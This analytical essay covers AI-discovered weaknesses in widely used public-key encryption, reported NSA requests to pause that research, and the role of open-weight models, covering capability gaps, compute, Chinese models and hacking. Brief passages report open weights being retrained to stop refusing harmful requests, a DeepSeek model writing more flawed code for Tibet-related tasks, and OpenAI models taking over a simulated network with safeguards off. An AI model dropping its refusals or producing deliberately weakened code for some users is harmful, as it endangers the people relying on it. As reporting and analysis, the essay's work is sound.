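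Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

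Neither the companies nor the government named the encryption affected, but some clues exist. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance tells operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods it has never approved for such networks, including some that secure websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. The guidance does not describe any of these methods as broken, and it suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discoveries, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

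A weakness in encryption can be serious even if no one can yet use it to read messages. With the best published methods, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes roughly 2¹¹² steps, and a 3,072-bit key roughly 2¹²⁸. Suppose someone found a method a million times faster for both. A billion machines, each doing a trillion steps a second, could then break the smaller key in about two months but would need more than 10,000 years for the larger one. A larger key would therefore be a good stopgap against a speed-up of that size, but little help against a method that removed most of the difficulty.

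Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published papers on a different discovery, about lattices, the mathematics behind the most important of the post-quantum standards. Many people confused this with the secret findings, which concern encryption in use now and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The joint statement confirms that the two discoveries are unrelated.

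The basic idea of lattice encryption is to hide a secret behind small errors. Suppose the secret is a pair of numbers, 3 and 5. The owner publishes two sums:

- Twice the first number plus the second is about 12 (the true answer is 11).
- The first number plus three times the second is about 17 (the true answer is 18).

Someone who treats the published answers as exact will get 3.8 and 4.4, which round to the wrong pair, 4 and 4. An attacker could try every pair when there are only two unknowns, but real systems use hundreds, and no published method can find them in a practical amount of time. The problem is equivalent to finding the nearest point in a grid, called a lattice, with hundreds of dimensions.

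To keep keys short, the main standards use structured lattices, in which the multipliers follow a repeating pattern. Anthropic's papers propose a way for a quantum computer to exploit some of these patterns. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, wrote that the attack would need computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) adds that it does not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes, and that unstructured lattices are unaffected. Anthropic described the result as a reason to have less long-term confidence in structured lattices, but said it has no practical consequences today.

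In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) also saw no immediate threat but thought preparation was urgent. The papers are a reason to keep studying the new standards, and perhaps to develop alternatives to structured lattices, but not to stay with older encryption. A large enough quantum computer would certainly break the older encryption, which now also has a secret weakness.

### Reported requests to stop the research

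Most of what is known about the NSA's role comes from unnamed sources. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the story came out. The Information first reported that OpenAI was keeping its AI away from encryption-breaking mathematics. Three days later, the New York Times attributed this pause, and a similar one at Anthropic, to a request from the NSA. Axios and Reuters published longer accounts on 6 December.

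*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies had been talking to the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

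The Reuters account, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), describes proposed rules that the NSA has shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

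Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The accounts differ on the pauses. One of Reuters' two sources said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and both said that Google had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and it describes testing models' code-breaking abilities before release as the companies' normal practice.

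| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies begin private talks with the government about code-breaking | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic pauses its research | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's research almost stops | Unnamed sources |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers | Public record |
| 30 November | First press report that OpenAI has held back | Press report |
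| 2 December | Government warning; eight companies back faster upgrades | Public record |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Public record |
| 8 December | The NSA denies slowing technology | Public record |

The NSA told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it is working with AI companies because foreign intelligence services are targeting their models, research and staff. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the agency as saying its help keeps American technology secure, so that companies can develop it "at full speed with confidence". The agency also said it was advancing research that improves national security.

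The denial does not rule out a pause in one field of research, because in the quoted passages the agency did not say whether it had asked for one. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman of OpenAI came close to confirming the government's role. He called encryption a special case and said the government had correctly decided that "who sees what when" was its decision to make. His remark agrees with several outlets' reports, so the NSA probably did ask for a pause. The evidence for the proposed rules is weaker because it comes from only two people.

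### Why the NSA is stronger than in the 1970s

In 1977, when Martin Hellman's research worried the NSA, a professor and a few students could make such discoveries with mathematical talent and very little money. The recent findings came from models that only a handful of companies have, and turning those findings into a working attack might take a huge amount of computing power. The agency therefore knows where such research is likely to happen. This advantage could be temporary, because a mathematical idea is usually easier to follow than to discover. A mathematician who learned the main step might not need a frontier model to do the rest.

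The NSA also has fewer people to persuade. In the 1970s it had to deal with universities, journals and a public funder of science, and Congress would not pass a law letting it control them. In 2026 it mainly needed the agreement of three companies, and all three had reasons to agree. They sell to the government, their own systems rely on the same encryption, and none would want to be responsible for a method used to empty people's bank accounts. Anthropic was also challenging its blacklisting in court and may have wanted to appear cooperative, though there is no evidence that this influenced its decision.

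Outsiders could test the discoveries of the 1970s because the papers included the method, but now they have almost nothing to test. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian complains that the public has to rely on "analysis and breadcrumbs". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, published a single statement. The statement (NIST, 2026) appeared late on 3 December and, by Soghoian's account, names no algorithms and gives no technical details. He found the NSA's guidance more useful, although many cryptographers distrust the agency.

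Anthropic handled its lattice papers more openly than the secret findings. It gave the papers to a group of outside cryptographers and the government before publication, then put them online for anyone to examine. Within days, Goldwasser and others could explain in public why the result was not an emergency. Outside experts cannot assess the secret findings in this way because only a small group knows what they are.

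A company could demonstrate an attack without revealing how it works. An outsider could multiply two large primes and publish the result, which would be too big for any published method to factor. If the company sent back the two primes, anyone could check the answer by multiplying them. But this would work only if the company's method were already practical for numbers of that size, and foreign intelligence services would learn that the attack was possible.

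The state's ability to stop publication has changed the most. In the 1970s it failed to stop researchers from publishing, largely because they wanted to publish and their universities supported them. The companies that hold the new findings have agreed to keep them secret, so nobody who knows them is asking a court for permission to speak. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the findings are sworn to secrecy. If they broke their word, they would risk losing access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers.

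This is a recent change. In July, Anthropic openly published two code-breaking results from its model Claude Mythos. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data with a shared key. Green (2026) could comment on both the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*.

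A security clearance would make it much harder for researchers to disclose their work, since people who reveal classified information can go to prison. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and Reuters describes the proposal as the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s. A researcher who refused could sue, as Daniel Bernstein did, but his case set no binding precedent, and company employees may prefer to keep their jobs.

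George Davida feared that voluntary review of papers would become compulsory, but this did not happen in the 1980s. If the NSA turns the reported pauses into formal rules, his fear will have come true about 45 years later, in a field where far fewer people can object.

### The case for delay

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and wait for a fix before publishing. Apple took about ten days to fix the flaws that attackers used against Ahmed Mansoor. A flaw in the mathematics of encryption is much harder to fix, because engineers have to replace the method in every browser, bank, phone and power station that uses it. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish replacing theirs. Their most important systems must change how they agree on keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods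 now, attackers could start work years before most organisations had finished upgrading.

Delay can also protect some of what spies have already collected. The NSA says that adversaries are storing encrypted data to decrypt later, as Sabin (2026) also reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. According to a rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca, some information will come out too early if an attack becomes practical in less time than the upgrade takes plus the time the information must stay secret. For example, a hospital that must keep its records private for 20 years and takes five years to upgrade is safe only if no attack becomes practical for 25 years. For a company whose secrets matter for two years, every year of delay helps a great deal.

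These arguments support keeping an attack secret for a time, but not stopping the research. Goldwasser supports working closely with national security agencies and disclosing discoveries carefully, but she opposes slowing discovery itself. She thinks encryption is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. Her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in encryption, but the history supports her view. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had considered it promising only weeks earlier. If nobody had been allowed to attack SIKE, people might now be relying on it.

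The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies that have reportedly paused their work at the government's request may have been politely expressing disagreement.

Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade people to upgrade. A hospital or water company with a small budget wants to know which of its systems are in danger and how soon, and the public statements include neither. Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are, and they have brought forward their own upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is one of the best clues available. Officials could help by naming the affected methods and estimating how much weaker they are, without describing the attack.

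It also matters who decides how long to wait. An agency that sees every discovery first could keep the useful ones for spying and call the delay a precaution. In this case the NSA warned the public, and according to VandeHei it did so sooner than even the companies had expected. That counts against the idea that it wanted to exploit the weaknesses quietly, but the reported proposals would not require it to give a warning next time. A fixed deadline for telling NIST and the makers of affected products would reduce the danger.

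### What users can do

Most people cannot choose the encryption in their apps and do not need to. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) advise them to install software updates promptly, because updates will deliver the new encryption methods. They also recommend unique passwords and two-factor authentication, so that a weakness in one service does not expose people's other accounts.

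Signal began adding post-quantum protection in 2023, and Apple's iMessage began in 2024. Both combine an older method with a lattice method, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods to read a message. Messages would stay protected if the secret weakness in the older method turns out to be severe, or if someone instead finds a practical attack on lattices. Google and Mozilla, which make the browsers Chrome and Firefox, have sped up their moves to newer encryption since the warning, according to Reuters.

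A software update cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. How many of them the attacker could read depends on how the software handled its keys. Someone who uses PGP may keep the same published key for years, so an attacker who broke it could read every recorded message sent to it. Signal and modern web connections frequently switch to new keys, so an attacker must break each one separately. If breaking each key costs thousands of dollars, a state could read the messages of a few chosen targets but not everyone's.

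People also have replacement encryption methods to move to because of work that began long before the warning. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers from around the world to propose post-quantum methods, and they spent years publicly attacking one another's designs. The NSA is now telling the owners of the most sensitive US networks to adopt the winners. Academics designed these standards to resist quantum computers, but the standards also protect people from weaknesses that the academics did not know existed.

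### Why a monopoly is unlikely to last

The NSA can ask American companies to stop, but it has no such influence over laboratories in other countries. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The strongest evidence for his view is that Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months. A third laboratory with a similar model could probably do the same.

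One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Those estimates are about general ability, so they don't show that China has nearly caught up in code-breaking. But a pause that lasts longer than the American lead gives other countries a chance to find the same weaknesses first.

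The government's best reply is that if companies do this research, China may be able to steal findings it cannot yet make itself. That is a good reason for a short pause while companies improve their security. This argument weakens as foreign models improve, because a laboratory that can find a weakness itself does not need to steal it.

Nationality rules could also drive away some of the people most likely to help. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and under the proposed rules the companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict the work to Americans. One source told Reuters that the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who could then no longer read it themselves. They could take their skills to a university or company abroad.

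Even with more competition, the public might not learn of a breakthrough. GCHQ kept its own discovery of public-key cryptography secret for more than twenty years. A Chinese laboratory that found a way to break widely used encryption might give it to China's intelligence service, and the first sign might be stolen data. A researcher outside both governments' control who found it could publish, as Hellman did. Until someone did, two or more states might be reading the same messages, each believing that only it could.

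## Openly released AI models as a counterweight

If a few companies and governments hold the most capable AI systems, one response is to release capable open-weight models, which anyone can download. Supporters hope these models will spread too widely for any government to recall, as PGP, the encryption software for private messages, did. Open models make people less dependent on AI companies, but they do much less to balance the power of a state, because what an owner can achieve with a model depends on how many chips they have to run it.

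### The case for spreading AI widely

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes one of the broadest arguments. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed developing technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, secure software and encryption, faster than technologies that help people attack. He reasoned that where defence is easy, people need less protection from a central authority. In nine Twitter polls, he also asked whether people would rather let a single group monopolise advanced AI or delay it for everyone by ten years. A majority chose the delay every time, though his followers are not typical of the public.

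In *Balance of power* (2025), Buterin explained why he expects power to concentrate unless people deliberately spread it. If a company with twice its rival's resources can make more than twice the progress, its lead grows every year. These leads used to be limited because large organisations were clumsy and ideas leaked out as employees changed jobs. Buterin thinks automation is making size less of a handicap, and that many modern products let customers use a technology without being able to copy or change it. He suggested that governments push companies to share more.

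Buterin doesn't think that spreading technology is enough to make AI safe. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he also suggested a way to halt large-scale AI in an emergency. The most powerful chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week. Each permission would cover every machine in the world, so the bodies could not shut down the chips in only one country. This would deliberately create a central point of control, whereas the cypherpunks wanted to build systems without one.

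The practical benefits of open models are easier to demonstrate. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, people can run these models without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw them. A journalist could search leaked documents on an offline computer without relying on a company that the police could compel to cooperate.

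Users of closed models can lose access to them. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended by US export controls* reports that a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for foreign nationals in 2026. People who had already downloaded an open model could keep using it.

### Misuse by criminals, terrorists and states

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer watch for abuse or ban users. Anyone with the skill, including a terrorist group, needs only one copy to retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions both biological and hacking capabilities among the risks.

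States can misuse open models too. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help fix a tool for monitoring posts about protests in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI could read the conversations and close the accounts, but Meta could not monitor or shut down a copy of Llama running on someone else's computer.

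An open model is as useful to the people doing the surveillance as to the people trying to avoid it. This is an important difference from encryption software such as PGP, which can hide a criminal's messages but cannot help the police read a million people's posts.

Developers can reduce some of the danger before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The method is less suitable for preventing hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

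Ben Goertzel, who founded the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* that a decentralised network would be safer than control by a company or a government. But he admits that someone could copy part of the network and retrain it for harmful purposes. To prevent this, he would split its most valuable component into encrypted shares. As a simple illustration, someone could split the number 7 into 25, −30 and 12 and give each part to a different person. All three could recover the 7 by adding their parts, but no two of them could.

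Goertzel wants to split the component that chooses each step of reasoning. The network's computers would work out the next step together, without any of them holding the whole component. He acknowledges that an attacker could still imitate the system by studying its answers, or control it by running many of its computers under false names. He has only begun to work out the mathematics. His design would also remove the main attraction of an open-weight model, because nobody could keep a complete copy.

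### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with the best models of any kind. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

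The four-month figure is generous to open models, because an open model counts as having caught up with an older leader if their test scores are not clearly different. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI has also found that the best score rises by 14 points a year, which is 7 points in six months, close to the measured gap of 8.

Open models may also do better on tests than in real use, because some developers tune them to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private tests.

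These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview in late February 2026 and gave it to a small group of partners in April. If unreleased models are between two and six months ahead, a rough estimate of the full gap is:

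| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind the public frontier | 6 months | 6 months |
| Unreleased models ahead of the public frontier | 2 months | 6 months |
| Total | 8 months | 12 months |
| Total at 14 points a year | 9 points | 14 points |

Starting from four months instead of six gives a total of 7 to 12 points. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and GPT-5, released eleven months later, are 14 points apart.

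The gap changes with every major release. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, scored 157, about 5 points below the best public model at the time. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 17 points above Kimi K3, though newer open models may have narrowed the gap since.

Companies may also start keeping their best models internal for longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and only a fifth expected a public release. A company might gain more by using such a model to improve its next one than by selling access to rivals. Open models could then stay a few months behind the best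 released models while falling further behind the best internal ones.

### Why copying a model differs from copying PGP

Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP as an individual programmer, and anyone with a personal computer could run it. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, requires an industrial-scale facility. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. The hardware had cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of electricity, as much as 250,000 households.

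Few organisations own such machines. In Pilz and colleagues' data, which cover only part of the world's total, the United States had about 75 per cent of AI supercomputing power and China 15 per cent. Companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023.

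Volunteers have tried to compete by training models on scattered machines linked over the internet. The main difficulty is that the machines must keep exchanging updates to the model. A full set of updates for a model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes, which a home connection uploading 20 megabits a second would need 16 hours to send once. Newer methods let each machine work alone for a while and then send a compressed summary of its changes. Compressing the updates a hundredfold cuts the upload time to about ten minutes.

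Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, is one of the largest models that people have trained from scratch in this way. Its contributors earned cryptocurrency and used data-centre chips rather than home computers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of training text, so 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion fragments require roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The table compares this with an earlier volunteer model, INTELLECT-1, and with Epoch AI's estimates for three company models. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

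| Model | Trained on | Operations | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Scattered machines | 6 × 10²² | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Scattered machines | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026, open weights) | Moonshot's computing power | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI's computing power | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 140 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI's computing power | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,050 |

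INTELLECT-1 scored 100 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as a small model that Meta had released 21 months earlier. The best models at the time scored about 137. Volunteers can adapt and shrink the models that companies publish, but they cannot yet train a leading model.

Running a large model is expensive too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, almost 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Sixteen data-centre chips could hold them and leave enough memory to run the model. At Colossus's average cost per chip, that hardware would cost about $560,000, and it would use as much electricity as 20 households.

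Smaller models are much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. People can also rent chips by the hour, but then they depend on a company that can cut them off.

The most important difference from PGP is that the power of AI depends on how many copies its user can run. One copy of PGP protected its user however many computers the NSA owned. A group with sixteen chips could run one copy of Kimi K3, while a machine like Colossus could run 12,500. A state with the same model as its critics but more chips can read more messages, test more software and write more propaganda than they can.

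Open models are most useful for tasks that need only one copy of the model, such as checking a program for flaws or translating a document in private. They do little to limit a state that uses AI in place of officials and soldiers, because giving citizens an AI model does not make the state depend on their cooperation again.

### Dependence on China

People who use open models rely on companies continuing to publish them. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that wide access would make society safer. But Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's servers.

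Most of the strongest open models are now Chinese. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, scored 143 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, about 14 points below the Chinese model Kimi K3. Chinese open models can also be cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that a standard run of a simulated attack on a company network cost $85 with a leading American model from earlier in the year, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack.

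On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on US dependence on Chinese AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes two of the report's examples. Airbnb uses customised Chinese models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks it would need six months to replace one of them, though it could replace most of the others more easily.

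The chairmen compared these models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. They warned that removing the models could likewise take years and cost billions, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives. A bill that Congress was considering in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

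The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A phone company depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, while Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States and has paid their developers nothing. The committees accepted that using US servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. The Chinese government cannot switch off a downloaded copy, but it could stop companies from publishing new models, and the old copies would then fall further behind each year.

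American action could also reduce the supply of open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can extract capabilities by sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. The committee wants to punish the illicit version of this practice. If the committee's finding is right, open models partly depend on the companies they are meant to counterbalance, and stopping the practice would widen the gap between open and closed models.

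A downloaded model also keeps the political biases its developer trained into it. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 per cent. In 2025 CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government claims as American models did. CAISI has an interest in promoting American AI, but Pan and Xu's independent results also suggest political bias in DeepSeek's model.

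Users can correct some of this because they have the weights. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Users would need the owner's help to retrain a closed model this way.

Other biases are harder to notice. CrowdStrike, an American security company, asked the same DeepSeek model to write programs and found serious flaws in 19 per cent of them. When the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training. Whether or not it was deliberate, a Tibetan exile group that used the model to write its own software would be less safe and would have little reason to suspect a problem.

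### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Open models could shift power fastest in hacking, since one flaw can expose millions of devices. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but still well below the strongest American models.

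The closed models have since advanced sharply. On 1 December, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The tests also had no active defenders, so real networks with alert staff would be harder to attack. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, people could download models with similar abilities during the first half of 2027. But UK AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the latest jumps.

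Criminals can carry out cyberattacks without the best AI models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency found their methods faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

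Defenders can use the same open models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change their tactics within a week as a criminal gang can.

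The evidence so far supports Papadatos in the short term. Browser developers publish the source code of many fixes before users receive the update, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The openness that let Andres Freund find the XZ backdoor also lets attackers find these flaws. Firefox's developers can reduce the danger by getting fixes to users sooner, but a hospital with old equipment may take months to install them.

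Defenders have better prospects in the long run. A software company can use the strongest closed models to search its own code for flaws several months before an equivalent open model appears, and each fix protects all its users. But this advantage depends on access to the closed models. Large firms can join an AI developer's trial of a new model, while the volunteers who maintain a small open-source project may have only an open one. This is a good reason not to restrict open models completely.

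Cheap hacking could also reverse the rise in phone exploit prices that spyware researchers probably helped cause. The Firefox attacks are worth much less than a phone exploit because they stop working once a user updates. But if an open model could find unknown flaws in phones for a few thousand dollars, governments with small budgets could afford to spy on far more people, unless Apple and Google used their own models to find and fix the flaws first.
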